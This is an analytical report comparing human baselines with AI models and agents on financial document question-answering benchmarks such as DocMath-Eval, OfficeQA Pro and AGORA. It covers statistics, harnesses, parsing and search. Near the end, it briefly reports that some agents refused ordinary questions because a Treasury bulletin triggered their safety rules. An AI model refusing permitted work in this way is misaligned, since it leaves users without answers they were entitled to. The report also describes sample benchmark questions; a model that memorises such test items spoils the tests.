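The human baseline for DocMath-Eval's complex long set is 76%, the average score of two licensed Chartered Financial Analysts, a qualification for investment professionals. Zhao and colleagues asked them to answer 25 randomly chosen questions, working separately, in four hours. One answered 18 correctly (72%) and the other 20 (80%).

The simple formula for the margin of error is unreliable for such a small sample. The Wilson interval is better. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it gives this range for the true accuracy:

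(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, *p* = 0.76 and *n* = 25, the range is 56.6% to 88.5%. Counting the analysts' answers as 50 separate observations would narrow it to between 63% and 86%. But the analysts probably had the same 25 questions and struggled with the same hard ones, so the wider range is safer.

Even the bottom of that range is above 44.0%, the best model score from 2024. The analysts therefore outperformed the 2024 models, but by an uncertain margin. Their lead over GPT-4o, which scored 36.7%, could be anywhere from 20 to 52 points. The 2026 agent's score of 50.7% is only 6 points below the bottom of the range.

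The analysts' score also limits how many of GPT-4o's errors could come from faults in the test. Even if the 24% of questions the analysts missed were all faulty, and GPT-4o missed them all too, its score of 42.0% with gold evidence would mean that it answered 55% of the sound questions correctly (42.0 / 0.76) and got the other 45% wrong.

The analysts also answered 25 questions from the complex short set and averaged 84%. They scored 8 points lower on whole filings, while GPT-4o scored 40 points lower. The analysts' drop has a margin of error of about 22 points, but even a 30-point drop, at the upper end of that range, would be smaller than GPT-4o's. The difficulty of the complex long questions seems to have affected the analysts much less than GPT-4o.

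### Unequal conditions

The analysts and GPT-4o worked under different conditions:

| Condition | Analysts | GPT-4o, headline result |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Probably the whole filing | Ten retrieved passages |
| Arithmetic | Probably a calculator or spreadsheet | In words |
| Limit on work | Four hours | 512 tokens per answer |
| Questions | 25 | 300 |

The paper does not say what tools the analysts had. It mentions search software only for the people who checked the annotations. Four hours for 25 questions is less than ten minutes each. Reading an average filing from this set would take more than two hours at 250 words a minute, so the analysts must have searched or skimmed.

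Some of these differences had little effect on GPT-4o's score. It reached 40.3% when given the whole filing and 41.0% when it wrote programs, so a gap of about 35 points remained in each case. The 512-token limit on answers may also have lowered its score, but Zhao and colleagues did not report a run with a higher limit, or one that combined the whole filing with programs.

The different samples are another weakness. If the analysts' 25 questions happened to be easier than average, their lead would look too large. Reporting GPT-4o's score on the same 25 questions would have removed this problem without extra work.

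### Baselines from older tests

The other two DocMath-Eval baselines come from the papers that introduced the original questions. Nobody measured them on Zhao and colleagues' revised versions. The paper's results tables also appear to swap two of the figures:

| Set | Human baseline in the text | Human baseline in the tables |
|---|---|---|
| Simple short | 91% | 91% |
| Simple long | 87% | 84% |
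| Complex short | 84% | 87% |
| Complex long | 76% | 76% |

The text is almost certainly right. Its 84% for the complex short set is the average of the analysts' two scores (88% and 80%), and its 87% for the simple long set matches the figure in the MultiHiertt paper. With these figures, GPT-4 Turbo's 81.0% on the complex short set is 3 points below the analysts instead of 6, and GPT-4o's 64.0% on the simple long set is 23 points below the human baseline instead of 20.

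The 87% that Zhao, Li and colleagues reported for MultiHiertt is an F1 score, which gives partial credit, so it is not strictly an accuracy. The 91% for the simple short set has a similar problem, because FinQA's human score is an accuracy but TAT-QA's is an F1 score.

#### FinQA

Chen and colleagues had two outside professionals answer 200 FinQA questions. The professionals scored 92.25% and 90.06%, an average of about 91%. Neither score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 200, so they may have skipped some questions. They also wrote out the steps of each calculation as a program, and 87% of these programs matched the recorded solution.

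The professionals may have made few mistakes of their own. They missed 8.8% of FinQA's questions, and the earlier estimate was that wrong answer keys and unclear wording could cause anyone to miss 10% to 11%.

Crowd workers recruited online, who were paid the same $2 per question as the experts, scored only 51% on FinQA and agreed with each other about 60% of the time. "Human performance" on FinQA can therefore mean 51% or 91%, depending on whether crowd workers or experts answered the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 82.7%, far above the crowd workers and about 8 points below the experts. The crowd workers may have lacked effort as well as knowledge, so expertise may not explain all of the 40-point difference.

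#### TAT-QA

For TAT-QA, Zhu and colleagues had their own annotators answer 301 questions about 50 passages. The annotators got 84.1% exactly right and scored 90.8 on F1. The researchers attribute some of the errors to tedious calculations.

The difference between the two scores comes from answers copied from the text, because numerical answers get no partial credit on either measure. Neither score measures how well people did on the arithmetic questions alone, the kind DocMath-Eval uses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.9% on TAT-QA, higher than both, although the marking rules may differ.

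### Two trials with opposite results

The two trials from 2026 used large collections of documents. For *OfficeQA Pro*, researchers at the software company Databricks tested three people and three agents on 30 questions about US Treasury bulletins. They ran the trial twice, first with the full archive and then with only the pages that contained the evidence:

| Who answered | Right pages: accuracy | Right pages: minutes | Full archive: accuracy | Full archive: minutes |
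|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, using PDFs | 51.1% | 19.2 | 34.6% | 31.4 |
| Agents, using PDFs | 71.1% | 5.3 | 50.0% | 15.4 |
| Agents, using extracted text | 72.2% | 2.1 | 56.7% | 3.5 |

Each accuracy and time is an average per question. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

People did better than models in the other trial. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used questions about workplace documents from eight fields, including finance. On a sample of 40 questions, graduate researchers scored 82.5%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 60.0%. The researchers got all five finance questions right, and no model got more than three. However, a perfect score on five questions is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 57%.

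The conditions differed in several ways:

| Condition | OfficeQA | AGORA |
|---|---|---|
| People | Three annotators who had written other questions for the test | Graduate researchers, number not given |
| Sample | 30 at random, including easy questions | 40, five from each field |
| Search tool | Archive website with keyword search | Text search in a code editor |
| Time | Recorded, each question in one sitting | No limit or average reported |
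| Marking | No numerical error allowed | Exact, apart from superficial formatting |

#### Expertise, search tools and marking

Expertise is unlikely to explain the two papers' opposite results. Neither paper describes its participants as finance professionals, and the OfficeQA annotators already knew the bulletins, which should have helped them. Guo and colleagues conclude that their questions need careful navigation and arithmetic more than specialist knowledge.

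The AGORA researchers had the same search tool as the agents, and it was better than what the OfficeQA annotators had. This may have widened the gap between the two human scores. But the OfficeQA annotators did worse than the agents even when they had the right pages, so poor search cannot be the main reason for that result.

The marking was strict in both trials. The OfficeQA annotators lost points for answers in the wrong unit, such as 19.519 trillion when the question asked for millions. One typed 0.8525 instead of 0.88525, a kind of slip the agents never made. Their most common mistake was choosing a similar figure, such as total public debt securities instead of total interest-bearing public debt. Rechecking could have caught many of these errors. The AGORA researchers may have had more time to check, but the paper does not report how long they took.

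#### Selection of the questions

Guo and colleagues chose their questions in a way that put models at a disadvantage. They removed every question that all three models in a panel could answer, then had people review the remaining questions and their solutions. They did not similarly remove questions that were easy for people. The 40 questions in the human trial represent the final test well, but not the unfiltered set. The OfficeQA sample, by contrast, included questions that earlier agents had answered correctly.

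Guo and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not on the panel, on a sample of 102 discarded questions, and it answered 92.2% correctly. Adding those questions to the 362 in the final test would raise the model's accuracy from 59.4% to about 67%. If people would also have scored 82.5% on the discarded questions, the filter would have had to remove about 860 of them to account for the whole human lead. The sample included at most 24 questions from each field, so the total number removed may be much higher than 102.

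#### Software and chance

The AGORA agents also used a very simple harness. On a different sample of 104 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 54.8% with that harness and 68.3% with OpenHands, a more elaborate one. A better harness might have removed much of the human lead.

Chance may have affected both results. In the AGORA trial, people answered 33 questions correctly and Gemini answered 24. By the formula for paired scores, this 22.5-point lead has a margin of error of 13 to 22 points, depending on how often people and Gemini failed on the same questions. In the OfficeQA trial, a score of about 50% by one person on 30 questions has a margin of error of 18 points. Averaging three people's scores reduces this margin, but not by much if they all fail on the same questions.

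The most likely explanation for the opposite results is a combination of question selection, the simple harness and the time people had to check their work. Neither trial shows how an experienced financial analyst would have done.

#### Short passages also overstate people's accuracy

People in the OfficeQA trial also scored higher with the right pages than with the full archive, so supplying the pages overstated how well they could do with the archive by 16.5 points. The difference for agents was 21.1 points with PDFs and 15.5 with extracted text. Both people and models therefore lose accuracy when the evidence is hard to find.

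The human score with the right pages provided may be too high. People first tried the questions with the full archive, so that they would not already know where the evidence was, and then tried the same questions again with the right pages. This practice could have raised their second score, whereas agents normally start each run with no memory of the previous one.

### Zero-shot for a trained professional

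Both a professional and a model in a zero-shot test can answer questions without practising on the test, but they may still have prior knowledge of finance. The professional has learned to calculate an operating margin through years of study and work, while the model has probably read the definition in textbooks during its training.

Many human baselines are not zero-shot. The people tested on TAT-QA and OfficeQA had written questions for the same tests, and those tested on AGORA had apparently helped with other questions. They had seen many solved examples and may have learned the test's conventions, such as how to round an answer. The comparison would be fairer if the model also received some solved examples, or at least a list of the conventions.

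The analysts in DocMath-Eval were probably the closest to a zero-shot baseline, because they do not appear to be among the seven people who prepared the questions. They would have known the usual formulas but, like a model, would have had to guess any unstated convention. They may have missed some of the 24% of questions they got wrong because they guessed a convention incorrectly.

### Other comparisons

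In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, models appear to beat people on questions about whole annual reports. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 86.7% and Kimi K2.6 83.5%, compared with a human baseline of 82.8%. But the models' scores exclude questions for which the retrieval software failed to find the evidence, while people had to find the evidence themselves and their score includes any failures to do so.

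The paper gives enough information to estimate the models' scores with these failures included. Twenty models failed 20,682 times on 2,967 questions, and retrieval caused 48.9% of the failures. If each model answered every question once, retrieval failed in about 17% of attempts. All the models received the same retrieved passages, so the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is:

0.884 × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 73%

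The model scored about 9 points below the human baseline. The retrieval software was deliberately simple and supplied only five passages, so a better system might close the gap. The people had no time limit, so the paper treats their score as an upper limit for analysts working to normal deadlines.

People did much worse when they went through each file only once. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, tested people with general office skills on questions about the content of Microsoft Office files. The same questions went to three AI products:

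| File type | People | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel | 45.9% | 72.6% | 71.1% | 61.0% |
| PowerPoint | 68.3% | 85.9% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Word | 78.6% | 68.7% | 91.5% | 55.3% |

In the paper's own results, Gemini scored lower than people on PowerPoint and Word files, and GPT-5.5 scored lower on Word files, although the paper states that all three products beat people on every type of file. All three did better than people on Excel files, which are the closest to financial tables. Shaik and colleagues suggest that people who read a file once can miss the relevant item, while software scans it systematically. The people answered only 76% of the Excel questions, so the scores may not be fully comparable.

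The same paper calls current systems "sub-expert" at multi-step analysis. The best product in its default mode scored 59.3% on a separate set of professional questions, graded against expert-written answers. This comparison assumes that experts would score 100%. The two analysts in DocMath-Eval scored 76%, so experts might also score well below 100% on these questions.

### What a better baseline would take

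The trials already include most elements of a fair comparison. Guo and colleagues gave people and models the same questions and hid the answers. The OfficeQA researchers gave people the same instructions as the agents, recorded their time and withheld the test's name so that they could not look up the answers. A better trial for this report's questions would combine these measures with experienced analysts, whole filings and a spreadsheet.

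The main obstacle is cost. Measuring an accuracy of about 76% to within 5 points takes roughly 280 questions:

1.96² × 0.76 × 0.24 / 0.05² ≈ 280

This would take one person about 45 hours at the DocMath-Eval analysts' pace of just under ten minutes per question, or almost 150 hours at the 31.4 minutes that people needed for each OfficeQA question. Finding out how much analysts differ would require testing several of them, which would multiply the total time.

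A single analyst's first answer may also be the wrong standard, because companies usually have someone check important figures. If the two DocMath-Eval analysts answered the same 25 questions, between 20 and 25 of those questions had a correct answer from at least one analyst. A reviewer who always recognised the correct answer could therefore have raised the score from 76% to between 80% and 100%.

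Many analysts will use a model and check its work. *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (2025) tested this approach on questions about banks' public disclosures. AI assistance cut the time for a first attempt at each question by 90% in one version of the experiment and by 70% in a more interactive one. Only a quarter of the questions had numerical answers, so the savings may differ for financial calculations.

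## Agents searching large archives of documents

An analyst often has to choose the right report before looking for the right page. A test that puts one filing in the prompt skips this step. FinanceBench added it in 2023 by having software search 360 filings, but the model had to answer from whatever passages the search returned. In newer tests, agents search the archive themselves and can search again until they have an answer.

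Databricks released OfficeQA Pro, a test of this kind, in March 2026. Its 133 questions are about the US Treasury Bulletin, a periodical on the government's finances whose issues total 89,000 pages and contain more than 26 million numbers. At about 820 tokens a page, the average in FinanceBench, the issues would total about 73 million tokens. Even a context window of a million tokens couldn't hold them, so the agent has to search.

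### How Databricks built the test

The Treasury published the Bulletin monthly from 1939 to 1982 and quarterly after that. Each issue has 100 to 200 pages of commentary, tables and charts. Issues from before 1996 are scans of paper documents. Many of the PDFs came with a hidden layer of machine-readable text, which the researchers removed so that agents would have to interpret the pages themselves. The tables have nested headings, changing units and long footnotes, and later issues often revise figures from earlier ones.

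Human annotators wrote the questions, each with a single answer that software can check. The headline scores allow no numerical error.

The 133 questions are the harder part of a set of 246. *OfficeQA Pro* excludes the other 113 as easy because two agents, one using GPT-5.1 and the other Claude Opus 4.5, both answered them correctly from clean text. Like the filter in AGORA, this makes an agent's score lower than it would be on the unfiltered questions.

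In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 80.2% on the full OfficeQA set and 69.0% on OfficeQA Pro, which implies a score of about 93% on the easy questions that Pro excludes.

### A question about eight years of interest

In one sample question, the agent has to fit a straight line to the interest charged on the federal debt in fiscal years 1961 to 1967 and use it to forecast 1968. The answer is the actual 1968 figure minus the forecast, in billions of dollars to six decimal places.

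The agent must first find the right table. *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes a set-up in which each issue is a text file with the year and month in its name. The agent runs one command per turn, for example to search every issue from 1968 for a phrase and show the lines around each match. It then has to decide which of the archive's interest figures the question refers to. The first match may not be good enough, because the instructions require the latest revised value unless the question specifies a date or document.

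The calculation uses ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight line. For seven consecutive years, the forecast for the eighth simplifies to a weighted sum, where *y* is the interest in each year:

forecast for 1968 = (−2*y*₁₉₆₁ − *y*₁₉₆₂ + 0*y*₁₉₆₃ + *y*₁₉₆₄ + 2*y*₁₉₆₅ + 3*y*₁₉₆₆ + 4*y*₁₉₆₇) / 7

These invented figures show how it works:

| Fiscal year | Interest, billions of dollars | Weight × interest |
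|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 9.0 | −18.0 |
| 1962 | 9.4 | −9.4 |
| 1963 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| 1964 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| 1965 | 11.2 | 22.4 |
| 1966 | 12.2 | 36.6 |
| 1967 | 13.0 | 52.0 |

The last column adds up to 94.2, so the forecast is 94.2 / 7 = 13.457143. If the actual figure for 1968 was 14.6, the answer is 1.142857.

If an early issue gave the 1967 figure as 12.9 and a later one revised it to 13.0, an agent that used the early figure would forecast 13.4 and answer 1.200000. Its input would be less than 1% off, but its answer would be 5% off, because the answer is a small difference between two large numbers. An agent that misread the 1963 figure would still get full marks, because that year has no weight in the forecast.

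### Results in March 2026

The models could answer almost none of the questions from memory. Without documents, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got three of the 133 right (2.3%), and GPT-5.4 got one (0.8%). Web search raised GPT-5.4's score to 11.3% and the other two to 3.0%. Memorised answers therefore cannot have contributed much to these models' scores, though they may be a problem with FinQA.

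With the archive as PDFs, the three models averaged 34.1%. Each ran in the harness that its own developer supplies: the Claude Agent SDK, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI. The researchers also tried two other set-ups, which replaced the PDFs with clean text and then replaced the developers' harnesses with one that Databricks had written:

| Model | PDFs, developer's harness | Clean text, developer's harness | Clean text, Databricks' harness |
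|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 29.3% | 42.9% |
| Average | 34.1% | 46.6% | 50.4% |

In a separate run, the agents received only the PDF pages that contained the evidence, and their accuracy was 13 to 21 points higher than with the full archive. This gap is much larger than the 1.7 points that GPT-4o lost when given whole filings in DocMath-Eval, or the 3 to 5 points that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lost when given whole documents in VELD-QA. Strong models may lose much more accuracy when they have to find the right document among hundreds than when it is already in the prompt.

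### Turning scanned pages into text

Before an agent can search a scanned table, software has to turn the image into text, a step called parsing. GPT-5.4 ran character-recognition software over the pages in batches, while Claude mostly opened files with its harness's reading tool. The researchers had installed the necessary software in advance because agents in early runs took two to four hours per question, much of it spent setting up tools to read PDFs.

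The clean text in the table comes from ai_parse_document, a Databricks product that converts PDFs to structured text. It raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 20.3 points, Gemini's by 11.3 and Claude's by 6.0. It also made the agents four to nine times faster. Gemini's average time per question fell from 26.4 minutes to 2.9, and its cost from $6.21 to $1.61.

The paper's summary gives a smaller figure for the benefit of parsing, an average relative gain of 16.1%, which seems to describe the runs in which agents already had the right pages. With the full archive, relative gains ranged from 12.5% to 62.4%.

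Databricks wrote the test, ran the comparison and sells the parser, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It also tried other parsers and reports that its own did best. The general finding does not depend on Databricks alone, because Anthropic also notes that every model scores substantially lower when it has to parse the raw PDFs.

The format of tables in the text can also affect scores. The researchers compared HTML, the format of web pages, with Markdown, a simpler format that needs fewer tokens. Since Markdown has no nested headings, they joined the levels of each heading into one label, such as "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total". Seven of the eleven models scored higher with HTML, usually by a few points or less. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 46.6% with HTML and 55.6% with Markdown, a difference as large as many between successive generations of models.

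### Why the harness changes the score

Changing the harness while keeping the model and the text the same raised Gemini's score by 13.6 points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 5.3. With 133 questions, a 5-point change could be due to chance, but Gemini's 18 extra correct answers are less likely to be. A more elaborate harness also raised GPT-5.5's score on AGORA.

One way a harness can affect accuracy is by changing how the model reads the documents. Gemini scored 51.1% when it was given the right PDF pages directly in the prompt and asked to answer in one reply, but 39.1% as an agent with the same pages. All the agents relied on external software to read PDFs instead of the model's own ability, and for Gemini the software may have been worse.

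Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite result, scoring 37.6% in one reply and at least 61% as an agent. An agent can run a program for a calculation such as the regression above, and it can go back to a page it has misread. These abilities may have helped Claude more than relying on external software hurt it.

#### Search tools

The search tool also matters. The researchers gave the same three models four ways to search the clean text, using Databricks' harness each time:

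| Search method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 57.1% | 51.1% | 42.9% |
| Embeddings | 45.9% | 39.1% | 26.3% |
| Embeddings with labels | 49.6% | 49.6% | 33.8% |
| Keywords and labelled embeddings | 53.4% | 51.9% | 45.1% |

The plain embedding search split the bulletins into pieces of 1,024 tokens. A piece from the middle of a long table could contain figures without the headings that explain them, so agents struggled to find what they needed. Adding labels such as the bulletin's date, the page heading and the table's title solved much of this problem. DocFinQA's retrieval software also splits filings into pieces, which may explain part of the models' loss of accuracy there.

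Keyword search, a much older method, did better than labelled embeddings for all three models. Unlike software that retrieves three passages once, an agent can keep changing its keywords until it finds the right table, and then read the lines above and below it.

#### Instructions and repeated runs

A harness also includes instructions, and these can reveal part of what a test measures. The prompt in *Muted Distillation* includes instructions not to rely on the first matching value and to prefer the latest revision. An analyst would have to know this or work it out. Databricks gave similar advice in its own tests, so an agent whose user forgets to mention revisions may do worse than the scores suggest.

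A harness can run the same question several times and choose the most common answer. The researchers tried this with up to four runs. It helped weaker agents more than stronger ones, whose answers varied less from run to run. A score from one run is therefore not equivalent to a score from a vote of four, which takes four times as much compute.

### Scores since March 2026

Scores on OfficeQA Pro have risen quickly, but the documents reached the models in different forms:

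| Date of report | Model | Form of the documents | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | PDFs | Databricks | 48.1% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Probably PDFs | Databricks | Just over 50% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Page images | Databricks | 57.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Extracted text | Anthropic | 66.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Extracted text | Anthropic | 67.1% |
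| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Extracted text | Anthropic | 69.0% |

The GPT-5.5 result comes from OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026), which calls GPT-5.5 the first model to pass 50%. That can only be true for agents that parse the PDFs themselves, because GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed 50% in March when given clean text.

The same page says GPT-5.5 made 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4, which is hard to reconcile with a score of just over 50%. GPT-5.4 got 63.9% of the questions wrong in March, so a 46% reduction would leave 34.5% wrong and give a score of about 65%. If GPT-5.5 instead gave 46% more correct answers, it scored about 53%, which is consistent with the reported score. OpenAI probably confused the two measures, unless it used a different baseline for GPT-5.4. The largest gains came from reading digits in old scans, so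 part of the progress since March is in visual recognition rather than financial reasoning.

The two results for version 5 of Anthropic's largest model suggest how much the form of the documents still matters. Anthropic describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 scored 57.9% when Databricks tested it with images of the pages, and Mythos 5 scored 67.1% when Anthropic tested it with extracted text. This 9-point gap is larger than the 2-point gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1, although the two companies' harnesses presumably differed in other ways too.

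Working with the whole archive in September, Fable 5.1 also beat GPT-5.4's best result from March (69.0% against 65.4%), even though GPT-5.4 had been given the right pages, clean text and web search in a single prompt. Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) describes improvements in reasoning and vision, both of which should help on this test.

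Some of the increase could come from models having seen the questions in training. Fable 5.1's training data extends to June 2026, months after the questions became public. In March, models scored near zero when answering from memory, but that is reassuring only about the models of that time. Repeating the test without documents would be an easy way to check newer ones.

Tests with the same name can also contain different questions. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses a sample of 100 questions under the name OfficeQA Pro, but half of them are labelled "easy". Databricks made OfficeQA Pro by leaving out the easy questions, so scores on this sample should be higher than those in the table for the same agent.

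### A second archive

High scores on one archive may reflect developers' familiarity with it. Developers who have worked with the Treasury Bulletin for months can adjust their agents to its layout, revisions and common questions. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a second version of the benchmark, which uses a different archive to test agents on unfamiliar documents.

This version, from 2026, has 90 questions about the US government's accounts of its receipts and expenditures from 1793 to 2024. The archive has about 1,400 PDFs and 120,000 pages. Its oldest documents use the long s, as in "Treaſury", and "do." for "ditto". One question asks how much John Jay, the first chief justice, earned in the second half of 1793. The page lists four payments to him, some labelled only "do.", and the agent has to add only those from July and November. The arithmetic is trivial, but an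 agent that does not understand the abbreviation could miss a payment.

Other questions need much more data. One requires finding eight years of spending by five government departments and agencies in eight annual reports, then applying a specialised forecasting method. The average question draws on 6.7 documents, and the most demanding draws on 24.

This is a larger step up from the first version than Databricks' own comparison suggests. Databricks reports that 74.4% of the new questions need four or more sources, compared with 62.4% in OfficeQA Pro, but the older percentage probably counts pages rather than bulletins. If 62.4% of the older questions needed four or more bulletins, the average would be at least 2.9 bulletins per question, and Databricks puts it at about 2. In the list of sources in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, 14 of the first 18 hard questions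 have all their evidence in a single bulletin.

An agent is also more likely to make an error when it has to use more documents. At 95% accuracy per document, with independent errors, it would get everything right in 90% of cases with two documents, 71% with 6.7 and 29% with 24.

#### Questions written by software

People wrote the questions in the first version, but AI agents wrote most of those in the second. An agent received a period, a topic, a method of analysis and a target number of documents, searched the archive for evidence and wrote a question. Other agents tried to solve it from scratch, and another checked their solutions. People reviewed the remaining questions and kept only those with one clear interpretation and a correct answer. Databricks also removed questions that models could answer from memory or by searching the web.

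This process is faster than writing questions by hand, and the independent solutions should catch many mistakes in the answer key. However, agents that share a misunderstanding, such as which revision to use, could all reach the same wrong answer, which only the human reviewers could then catch. The process might also favour questions that current agents can solve, since it keeps only questions with a verified solution, but scores are still low.

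#### Default agents, Genie and the competition

Databricks compared the developers' own harnesses with Genie, its commercial agent for questions about company data. It reports two sets of averages:

| Models compared | Developer's harness | Genie | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol) | 37.5% | 52.8% | 15.3 points |
| Five | 26.0% | 50.0% | 24.0 points |

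The two sets are easy to mix up because the announcement gives the 37.5% baseline and the 24-point gain in the same paragraph. Adding these figures would give 61.5%, higher than any of Databricks' configurations scored. The five models include weaker ones, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 15.6% in its developer's harness. Genie helped the weaker models more, which also raised its average gain.

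Databricks sells both Genie and the parser, so here too it is reporting its own product's success on its own test. The comparison also changes both the harness and its input, because Genie works from text that the Databricks parser has already extracted, while the other harnesses work from the PDFs. In the first OfficeQA Pro, clean text alone raised the average score by 12.5 points, and switching to Databricks' harness added less than 4. Much of Genie's advantage may therefore come from the parsed text, which a user could supply to any agent. Databricks has published this text, so other researchers can test whether it does.

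Claude Fable 5 cost an average of $37.36 per question in its developer's harness, because it often got stuck trying to parse many documents. With Genie, it cost about a ninth as much and scored 14.4 points higher. The lower cost excludes parsing the archive, which is worth paying for only if users ask enough questions about the same documents.

Databricks originally built the test for a competition called the Grounded Reasoning Cup. Eleven university teams entered agents without having seen the archive. Their average score was 41.1%, and the winning team reached 63.3%, or 57 of the 90 questions. Genie's best result was 60%, or 54 questions, which is too close to the winning score to rank the two. The winning entry shows that a harness that isn't a Databricks product can do well, although the teams had support from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

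### Documents outside finance

Most tests of this kind use financial documents. DocMath-Eval, DocFinQA, FinanceBench, FinIndices and both versions of OfficeQA all use the accounts of companies or governments. These documents are public and full of tables, and questions about them can usually be answered with a single number. Laboratory reports and engineering manuals may have different difficulties, such as values that appear only in a graph, so results from financial tests may not apply to them.

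Some tests, including AGORA and VELD-QA, cover other fields. GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on PDFs from ten professions, including healthcare, engineering, law and insurance. One type of task requires the model to interpret drug-dose tables that span several pages.

Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1 met 85.4% of the marking conditions on GDP.pdf when it had only the document, and 85.1% when it could also run code and enlarge parts of a page. Tools made a difference on OfficeQA but not here, possibly because each GDP.pdf task comes with its document, so the model doesn't have to search for it.

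These scores measure the share of conditions that the model satisfied, not the share of tasks it completed. Claude Fable 5 satisfied 82.7% of the conditions without tools in Anthropic's test, but Agentpedia, a website that compiles scores, lists the same model at 29.8% on GDP.pdf. The lower figure is probably the share of tasks in which the model satisfied every condition. The two figures are compatible, because if a task had six or seven independent conditions and the model met each 82.7% of the time, it would meet all of them in 26% to 32% of tasks. The stricter measure seems more relevant for a table of drug doses.

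Tools made a much larger difference on Chartography, another Surge AI test. It has 100 tasks about specialised charts, such as survival curves from medical trials and Bode plots, which show how a system responds to different frequencies. Experts set a range of acceptable answers for each chart because values read from a curve are approximate. Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% by looking at the charts and 86.2% when it could crop the images and analyse them with code. The tasks don't involve long documents, but an agent reading a scientific report would face the same problem once it had found the right figure.

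### Why failures are harder to trace

Unlike a model given the whole document in its prompt, an agent searching an archive can open the wrong file, stop searching too early or run out of money before finishing. Tests on archives therefore measure how well the agent plans a search, chooses between versions of a figure and decides when it has enough evidence, none of which a whole-document prompt requires. Fin-RATE showed that following one company over several years is difficult, and in an archive the agent must also find each year's report.

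The price of this realism is that a wrong answer could come from any of these steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro's four results on OfficeQA Pro show how hard it is to divide the blame:

| What the agent received | PDFs | Clean text |
|---|---|---|
| Full archive | 18.1% | 29.3% |
| Right pages | 39.1% | 46.6% |

Supplying both the right pages and clean text raised accuracy by 28.6 points. If the clean text is supplied first, parsing accounts for 11.3 of these points and search for 17.3. If the right pages are supplied first, search accounts for 21.1 and parsing for 7.5. Neither order is more correct. The two problems overlap because a keyword search cannot find a word that the parser has misread. If the software turned "Treaſury" into "Treafury", a search for "Treasury" would miss the page, and the parsing error would look like a failed search in the agent's log.

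Gemini missed the other 53.4% of questions even with the right pages in clean text, and these misses are also hard to explain. The agent may have chosen the wrong row, used an outdated figure or made a mistake in the calculation. About a fifth of OfficeQA Pro's questions also need information from outside the archive, such as inflation rates, so the right pages do not always contain everything needed. Some answers in the key may also be wrong. Databricks has already revised some questions, and outside users suggested some of the changes.

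Parts of the harness unrelated to documents can also affect a score. In March, some agents refused to answer because a bulletin's contents triggered their safety rules, though this happened less often with clean text. Anthropic ran Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, and an older Claude model took over any request the safeguards blocked. Fable 5.1's score of 69.0% may include a few answers from that older model.

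Reading the agents' logs is more helpful than looking at their final scores. Databricks found from the logs that Fable 5 was repeatedly trying to parse the same kinds of file, at great expense. Logs can also show mistakes behind correct answers, such as a misread 1963 figure in the interest question, which the marking software would not detect. But someone has to work out which tool calls went wrong, and an agent may make a hundred for one question, as GPT-5.4 did on average in Databricks' harness.
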